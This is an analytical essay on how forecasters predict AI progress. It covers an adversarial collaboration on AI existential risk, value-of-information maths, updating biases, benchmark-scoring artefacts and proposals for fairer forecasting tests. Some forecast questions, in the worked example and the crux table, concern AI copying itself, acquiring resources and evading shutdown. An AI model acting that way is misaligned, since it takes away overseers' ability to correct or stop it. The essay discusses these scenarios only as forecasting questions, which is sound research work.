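The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report recruiting 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants held about 35 moderated one-hour video calls in pairs.

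| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The debates may explain only part of the five-point fall in the concerned group's median. Of the six people who lowered their forecasts, three credited the way governments and the public were responding to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Everyone took part in the debates, so there was no comparison group to show how far the news alone would have changed their forecasts. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

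Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result either, because in a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used. Academic opponents who collaborate seem to change their minds somewhat more. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated. However, those scholars usually ran new studies together, whereas the AI participants mostly exchanged existing arguments, so they learned less that was new and had less reason to change their minds.

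### Calculating what a question is worth

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 candidate "cruxes", questions whose answers might change people's forecasts of catastrophe. Nearly all would resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four that the researchers had worked out more carefully.

For each question, a participant gave the probability of the event, P(C), and the probability of catastrophe if it happened, P(U | C). The researchers worked out the probability of catastrophe if it didn't happen from the martingale property:

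P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) · P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

They then calculated the question's value of information, which is the average improvement a person expects in their score on the catastrophe question from learning the answer. They used a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, because it gives more weight to changes between very small probabilities:

value = P(C) · D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) · D(P(U | not C), P(U))

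Here D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)], which is zero if the forecast stays the same and grows the more it changes.

In the researchers' example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her risk estimate to 28% if it did. Her estimate must therefore fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. With logarithms to base 10, the value of learning whether AI does this is 0.0045, or 2.1% of the 0.217 she would gain from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. Questions with about this much value ranked among the concerned group's best.

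### Why the best question closed so little of the gap

Even each person's own best question was typically worth only 5.3% of the crystal ball to a concerned participant and 9.5% to a sceptic. The table gives group medians for some of the questions. Each median was calculated separately, so a row may not describe any one person.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Chance, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned |
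|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 superforecasters' median for AI risk reaches 5% | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.10% | 6% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.20% | 40% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

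Both groups would update their forecasts most if people like themselves changed their minds. The typical sceptic wouldn't update at all if alignment researchers became much less worried.

The METR question reduced the expected disagreement between the two sides the most. In the median pair, a sceptic under the alias Blake started at 0.20% and a concerned participant called Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. The gap would widen to 30.3 points if METR made the finding (0.22% and 30.5%) and narrow to 19.2 if it didn't (0.196% and 19.4%). Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Weighted by that probability, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%.

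Even that one point depends on the compromise probability. Yael can't expect to become less worried, because a consistent forecaster's expected future forecast equals their current one (the martingale property). Using Yael's own 31.5% probability for the finding, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. It shrinks only if the finding is less likely than Yael thinks. The sceptics can't expect to move far either, because someone whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to it ever reaching 1%.

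Still, consistent forecasters can sometimes expect one question to resolve nearly all of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the risk at 1% and 40% but agree that it is 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% otherwise. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so in 2030 they will agree about the risk. The real participants had no such question, which is good evidence that their disagreement wasn't mainly about the next few years.

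Both groups also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. But the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the concerned group expected this in 2045. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to at least one of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, similar to the concerned group's 40%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) notes that sceptics tend to see change as gradual. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

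### Whether the promised revisions happened

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, but AI has almost certainly met the condition of the one about mathematics. That question's list of problems included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, and AI solved one of them in September 2026. A panel must still agree that AI found the key pieces of the solution. The sceptics had given this outcome twice the probability that the concerned group did, so the people less worried about AI forecast its abilities better on this question.

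Participants said they would revise their forecasts only slightly. The median sceptic would go to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant would be at 20% instead of about 24%. The study stopped collecting forecasts in May 2023, so its data can't show whether anyone kept to these figures. If the proofs have made a participant much more worried, that person either misjudged their reaction in advance or is overreacting now.

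Another question is whether AI will forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. If it does, the median sceptic's risk estimate would double to 0.20%. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute claimed in July 2026 that AI had reached parity with superforecasters. Dominus objects that on market questions the benchmark gives forecasters the current market price, which none of them has reliably beaten. A model could therefore do well just by copying the price. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still lead individual AI systems on another leaderboard.

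There are already signs that such promises are unreliable. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet one cut theirs from 60% to 30% during the project, partly because the public and policymakers were paying more attention. The researchers also asked participants twice for the risk of existential catastrophe if two AI disasters happened, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median answer was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour, which was below the group's starting point of 25%. If an hour's thought can change the answer this much, three years of real events could easily change it again.

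### Small steps in geopolitical tournaments

Geopolitical forecasters change their minds much more readily because their questions resolve within months. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts, while the least accurate tended either to confirm their first answer or to make rare, large revisions.

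People who made small updates were more accurate because their initial forecasts were better and didn't need to change much, so a poor forecaster wouldn't necessarily improve by making smaller updates. But training made forecasters more accurate, and the size of their updates helped explain the gain, which is some evidence that smaller updates improve accuracy. This fits Augenblick and Rabin's finding that volunteers in geopolitical tournaments moved their forecasts 20% too much, since smaller updates usually help a group that overreacts.

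Frequent updating suits AI forecasting at least as well as geopolitical forecasting. Some of the worst errors on AI benchmarks may have come from people who never revised an old forecast. Copying the small steps is riskier, because they work best when news arrives in small pieces and the first forecast was roughly right. Neither was true of the MATH benchmark in 2022, when the best score rose from about 7% to 50% in a day. If a forecaster gives fast progress a 20% chance and then sees a result 20 times as likely under fast progress as under slow, they should go straight to 83%. Getting there in steps of at most five points would take 13 updates.

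### Weak and strong evidence

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) measured how people's reactions depend on the strength of the evidence. It used a version of a classic experiment with two bags of coloured chips. In its simplest form, one bag has mostly red chips and the other has the same proportion of blue chips. Someone picks a bag at random and draws one chip, and the participant estimates the probability that it came from the mostly red bag. If 60% of the chips in that bag are red, a red chip should move the participant's estimate from 50% to 60%.

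In one experiment, 500 people saw signals of 16 different strengths. When the correct answer was 67% or more, they changed their estimates too little. Between 60% and 67% they were about right, and below 60% they changed their estimates too much. They treated the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong as they were.

A simple formula fits these answers well. If S is the natural logarithm of the true likelihood ratio, people behave as if it were

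0.88 · S^0.76

The two are equal when the correct answer is 64%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Applied to a forecaster who starts at 20%, the formula gives:

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Correct new probability | Predicted new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 21.6% | 22.5% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 43% | 39% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 83% | 65% |

Participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning and those with more practice at the task made smaller errors in both directions. When they could buy signals, participants bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

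Larger stakes don't remove the pattern. Augenblick and colleagues applied the belief-movement test to more than 5 million bets on sports and 4 million daily prices of stock-index options. Prices moved too much when the resolution date was far off and most news revealed little about the outcome, and too little when the date was close and news was more informative, though hockey was a partial exception.

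These experiments didn't test reactions to AI news, but if their findings carry over, forecasters would overreact to routine results and underreact to the few that matter most. A routine model release that slightly beats its predecessor might have a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favor of fast progress. Ten such releases, if independent, should raise a forecaster's probability of fast progress from 20% to 39%, but someone who overreacts to each one as the formula predicts would reach 52%. The overshoot may be smaller in practice, because people also give too little weight to the number of signals they have seen. A major breakthrough with a likelihood ratio of 20 should raise the probability from 20% to 83%, but the same person would reach only 65%.

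Some AI forecasts fit this pattern. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts seem to have moved too much overall, while the Hypermind forecasters barely raised their expectations for MMLU after its score had risen far more than they predicted. Lifland and colleagues' large revision in November 2026 is harder to classify, because nobody knows how strong METR's evidence was. AI forecasters have to estimate the strength of the evidence themselves, unlike the laboratory participants, who knew the mix of chips in each bag.

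## Is the underestimation real, or a product of how forecasts are scored?

Forecasters gave low probabilities to the scores that AI reached on MATH and MMLU, its gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad and its solution of a Millennium Prize problem. This record suggests that they underestimate AI, but good forecasters could have a similar record if the misses all had the same cause, or if people chose the questions or counted the answers in a way that favored fast progress.

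### Ten misses with one cause

Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 10% chance each, and all ten happen. If the events were independent, the chance of this would be one in ten billion, and the record would be a strong reason to distrust the forecaster. If a single cause drives all ten, so that they happen together or not at all, the chance is 10%, and the record is no worse than one missed forecast.

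Real AI questions lie between these extremes. Suppose the forecaster expects a 10% chance of a year of fast progress, in which each event is 90% likely, and a 90% chance of an ordinary year, in which each is about 1% likely. Each event still has a 10% chance overall, but there is now about a 3.5% chance that all ten happen and about an 80% chance that none do. Even though these probabilities are exactly right, the forecaster will appear to have slightly overestimated progress in most years and greatly underestimated it in one year out of ten.

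Benchmark scores tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one general factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. The next factor, which is hard to tell from noise, mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from other models.

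These figures probably overstate how closely forecasting errors go together. Newer models beat older ones on almost everything, so rankings would agree across benchmarks even if forecasters had foreseen every improvement. What matters for scoring is whether the surprises coincide. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r, then n questions tell us about as much about a group's average bias as

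n / [1 + (n − 1) · r]

independent questions would. With r = 0.5, ten benchmarks are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two.

Correlation between outcomes also makes it hard to tell which forecasters are skilled. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that when outcomes share a cause, a forecaster can top a leaderboard by betting everything on one scenario. If enough forecasters bet on different scenarios, one of them will look skilled whatever happens.

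However, a common cause can explain only one round of misses. Forecasters could have raised their estimates after the first misses in June 2022, but the Hypermind forecasters were far too low on MMLU again a year later, and the expert panel was far too low on FrontierMath in 2026. Forecasts were better in some of the years between, including 2025, when AI Digest's respondents were about right on most benchmarks. If we treat the period since 2021 as five independent years and assume that calibrated forecasters have a 10% chance of a bad miss in each, they would have two or more bad years 8% of the time and three or more 1% of the time. That is fairly good evidence of underestimation, but far weaker than a probability of one in ten billion would be.

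### Which questions people ask, and which resolve first

People write benchmarks for tasks they expect AI to get better at. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models initially score between 0.1% and 10%. It also cites Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, who suggests questions so hard that a model three times as good as today's would still score zero. The score on such a benchmark can rise much further than it can fall. In late 2025, *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that at least one family of models had already passed 80% on nearly all the pre-2025 benchmarks it studied. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the top models do badly on them.

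Scores on some benchmarks can rise without any progress in AI. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, consists of questions that every model tested at its release had failed, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering each of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and the makers throw out the 100 or so that it gets right. It scores zero on the 900 that remain. If it tried those again, it would get about 90 right, raising its score to about 10%.

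But forecasters could have allowed for the choice of benchmarks. A reader of Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) suggested looking up how fast scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The rise on MATH that surprised forecasters, from 6.9% to 50.3%, was about the same size. So the choice of benchmarks doesn't excuse the low forecasts, but it does mean that forecasters may not have underestimated progress on the kinds of task people don't write benchmarks for.

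The order in which questions resolve can make even a perfect forecaster seem to underestimate. Suppose someone gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening within ten years, and is right. After four years, about 13 have happened, and the other 87 are still open because they have six years left. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions will find 13 events that were each given a 30% chance, all of which happened.

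Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each one. The forecasts looked too low until the last deadline had passed, and then looked calibrated. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. Only 35 had a deadline still to come, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 questions made events seem 1.47 percentage points more frequent for the same forecasts.

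For AI the effect can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked in 2021 at 41 questions that asked when something would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd's median date and five before the date to which the crowd had given a 25% chance. It looked as if the crowd had badly underestimated AI. Dillon then checked how many of the 41 the crowd had expected to resolve by that time:

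| Crowd's chance that the question would resolve by then | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| Over 75% | 5 | 2 |

Even if every question in the last three rows had the lowest probability in its range, about six should have resolved, and four did. If anything, the crowd expected too much progress, although a shortfall of that size would happen by chance about one time in five. The first row is hard to judge because its probabilities could be anywhere from almost zero to 25%.

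Early resolution can't explain misses on questions with a fixed date. The June 2022 scores on MATH and MMLU and the December 2025 figure for AI revenue were going to be public on those dates whether they were high or low. Early resolution matters more when judging 2030 forecasts that AI has already overtaken. The fair comparison there is with the probability a forecaster gave to the event happening this early. AI researchers gave about 4% to AI solving a famous open mathematical problem this early, so that result is still surprising after correcting for early resolution. No one can make this correction for a group that gave only a median forecast for 2030.

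### Percentage scores follow an S-curve

A benchmark score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so steady progress tends to produce an S-curve, with gains that are slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the top. If a score goes from 2% to 10% in a year, one forecaster might expect another 8 points every year. Another might convert the scores to log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and expect the same step every year on that scale. The log-odds of 2% are −3.89 and those of 10% are −2.20, so the step is 1.69. Adding that step gives −0.50, or 38%, the next year and 1.19, or 77%, the year after.

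| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% | 42% |
| Constant log-odds | 10% | 38% | 77% | 95% | 99% |

By the second year the forecasts are 51 points apart, although both forecasters started from the same two scores and expected progress to continue at the same pace. If the S-curve is right, the first forecast will be much too low, even though the forecaster wasn't pessimistic about AI. Unlike early resolution, this is a real mistake, but it comes from misunderstanding percentages, and the forecaster may be right about how fast AI is improving.

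The S-curve also exaggerates some misses. A forecaster who predicts the right curve but places it a year too late would be 28 points too low in year 1, 39 points too low in year 2 and only 4 points too low in year 4, even though the timing error is the same throughout. A 39-point miss can therefore look like a failure to understand AI when the forecaster was off by only a year.

The table below applies both methods to three real benchmarks, continuing at the pace between the two earlier scores.

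| Benchmark and date | Earlier scores | Straight line | Constant log-odds | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, June 2023 | 44%, then 67.5% ten months later | 96% | 87% | 86.4% |
| FrontierMath, September 2026 | 2%, then 40.7% thirteen months later | 67% | 89% | 94% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 6.9%, then 50.3% ten months later | Over 100% | 96% | 69.6% |

Constant log-odds came closer in all three cases and was almost exact for MMLU. It was still 26 points too high on MATH, because a single model had produced nearly all of the earlier rise. The result also depends heavily on the starting point. The FrontierMath calculation gives 55% for September 2026 if it starts from the 24% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024, and 89% if it starts from the 2% of a few weeks earlier.

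The MMLU row counts against using the S-curve to explain all the low forecasts. Hypermind's median forecast was 72.5%, far below the 96% that a straight line would have given. That forecast was too low because the forecasters expected progress to slow sharply, not because they extended a line on the wrong scale. The S-curve explanation fits Todd better, since he says his forecasts were too low partly because he misunderstood how scores rise.

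Using log-odds is itself only a convenient assumption. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale on which equal steps always mean equal improvements in AI. A higher score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six AI systems on MMLU and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gap between a system's two scores was roughly the same for all six in log-odds, but not in percentage points. This is some support for using log-odds, though six systems is a very small sample.

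Lewis also doubts that AI progress sped up in 2024 as much as the measurements suggest. This matters because many forecasts were too low because they missed that speed-up. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks, so the same improvement in a model produces a bigger rise in measured ability. METR's time horizons may have a similar flaw. Roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks are very short and separate models less well than the longer tasks, so steady progress would seem to speed up once models could do the short ones. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Even if he is right, forecasters had to predict the measured scores, flaws included, and those were higher than they expected.

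A good fit to past data doesn't show which curve will forecast well. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted several curves to METR's data and found that an S-curve fitted much better than an exponential. Its model implies that progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough as big as reasoning models. The longest time horizon METR had measured was about 12 hours that month and about a working week by November, so either the breakthrough came quickly or the S-curve was wrong.

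Revenue forecasts help test whether the underestimation is real because revenue, unlike a percentage score, has no maximum and isn't designed to start near zero. Forecasters underestimated revenue as well. *AI 2027*, which many readers thought absurdly aggressive, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion a year at that point. Percentage scoring can't explain that gap, so at least part of the underestimation is real.

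### Forecasts that were too optimistic

A fair count has to include forecasts that were too high, and most of the famous ones concern subjects other than mathematics and programming. In 2016 Ford said it would have fully driverless cars carrying passengers commercially by 2021. It had none by then and dropped the project in 2022. In late 2026 driverless taxis operate in several American cities, but nearly all cars still need a driver. Geoffrey Hinton's five-year forecast about radiologists also reached its deadline in 2021, and hospitals still rely on radiologists to read scans.

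Household robots are behind schedule too. The median forecast in AI Impacts' 2016 survey was that a robot would be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. The robots of 2022 were far slower, and in 2026 few homes have a robot that does more than clean floors. Sam Altman thought that in 2025 AI agents might noticeably change what companies produce. Todd found no large effects on output or employment by October 2026, although most forecasters hadn't expected any so soon.

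I think the need for reliability explains more about the forecasts for cars and laundry than the fact that both involve physical work. Lewis points out that some tasks, such as controlling an aircraft, require near-perfect reliability, and anything less is equally useless. For others, such as making scientific discoveries, any success rate above zero could be transformative. An AI system that solves one open problem in 100 makes the news, whereas a car that handles 99% of journeys safely can't go on sale. Benchmark forecasts predict the best score any system will reach, which rewards occasional success, while driving forecasts depend on how cars perform at their worst. The same rate of progress could therefore make benchmark forecasts too low and driving forecasts too high.

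The radiology forecast looks more like a mistake about adoption. Reading a scan is a digital task, but a hospital with an excellent program for it may still want a doctor to take responsibility, talk to patients and handle odd cases. Sarma and colleagues list regulation, liability and the slow work of reorganising companies as reasons for such delays, and note that electricity took decades to raise measured productivity. They also describe a METR trial from early 2025 in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, though the programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but people who forecast economic effects from how useful AI feels could be misled in the same way.

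Companies and consumers have bought far more AI than forecasters predicted, which doesn't fit the claim that adoption is slower than people expect. The two are easier to reconcile because AI spending is still small relative to the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion a year is about a third of one percent of US GDP. Spending can grow several times faster than anyone forecast and still be too small to show up in national statistics.

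People remember the overestimates above because they failed, so a better comparison needs questions fixed in advance. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 111 such questions, commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, of which 69 had resolved. Across all the questions, the crowd showed no bias in either direction. It had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. It had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but that could easily be chance.

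The computing questions are weak evidence about whether people overestimate AI, so they don't show that the errors about AI cancel out. The largest misses on computing came from a spike in the price of graphics chips, which Prieto attributes to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Other questions were about supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations. Prieto was about 80% confident that the crowd really had underestimated progress on benchmarks, but expected forecasters to correct for it.

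AI Digest's survey for 2025 also mixed several kinds of question. Its respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, but they overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and the figure was about 0.6%. Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, and Epoch AI reports how many of these contained the result:

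| Question | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| AI revenue | 58% |

On average, the intervals contained the actual outcome 77% of the time, close to the 80% they should have. That is much better than the usual accounts of forecasters and AI suggest, but only about a third of respondents gave intervals, and they were probably the more careful ones.

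On general subjects, people tend to overestimate the chance that events will happen. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found this among users of Metaculus and another site, PredictionBook, especially for events further in the future. So something about AI benchmarks in particular leads people to guess too low, rather than a general habit of expecting too little change.

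### A better test

A test that could settle this would start with a fixed list of questions, written by people who aren't forecasting. It would need equal numbers of questions about benchmarks, physical tasks, adoption and the wider economy, so that nobody could score well just by being enthusiastic or sceptical about everything. The question writers would also have to specify the exact version of each measure and who does the measuring, because Costa is right that a dated forecast is partly a forecast about a measuring system. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through AI Digest's forecasting year. OpenAI's own figure for o3 on FrontierMath was about 24%, while the best that Epoch AI measured was closer to 19%.

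Forecasters should give full distributions instead of medians. For an event, that means a probability for each year and one for "never". Lehmann recommends this because it allows fair scoring at any time. For example, if someone has given 5% by 2027 and 30% by 2030, a scorer in 2027 can use the 5%. If a forecaster has given only a probability for 2030, the scorer should wait until 2030, even if the event happens next month. The scoring dates should be public from the start, so that nobody can time a verdict to follow a big breakthrough or a disappointing year.

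The same people should answer the same questions every six months or so. Spreading questions over several years would also be better than asking many at once. If errors within a year have a correlation of 0.3, fifty questions in one year give about as much information as three independent ones. Ten questions a year for five years give about as much as thirteen, if one year's surprises don't carry over into the next.

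Finally, the organisers should publish a simple trend forecast alongside the human ones, before any results are in. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) has a suitable method for benchmarks. It takes the best models so far and fits

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

where x can be the release date, a sets how steeply scores rise and b sets when the rise begins. With the date as x, this is the constant log-odds rule from the worked example. The size of the method's past errors can supply a range around its forecast. When a benchmark is close to its maximum, the organisers could switch to a combined scale such as the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models from different years on one line and finds a gain of about 0.55 units a year.

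Comparing human forecasts with a trend forecast shows whether past data could have predicted the progress that people missed, which a raw score can't show. If AI speeds up unexpectedly, both forecasts will be too low because the past data didn't show the speedup. If the trend is about right and the humans are far below it, as with MMLU in 2023, they had the information and didn't use it. If the forecasters' average Brier score were 0.20 and the trend's were 0.16, they would have done better to copy the trend, even if their arguments for a slowdown sounded reasonable.

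The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel already repeats some questions, but most of the questions in each wave are new. Repeating twenty old questions in every wave, with a trend forecast for each, would take little extra work and could start with the next survey.
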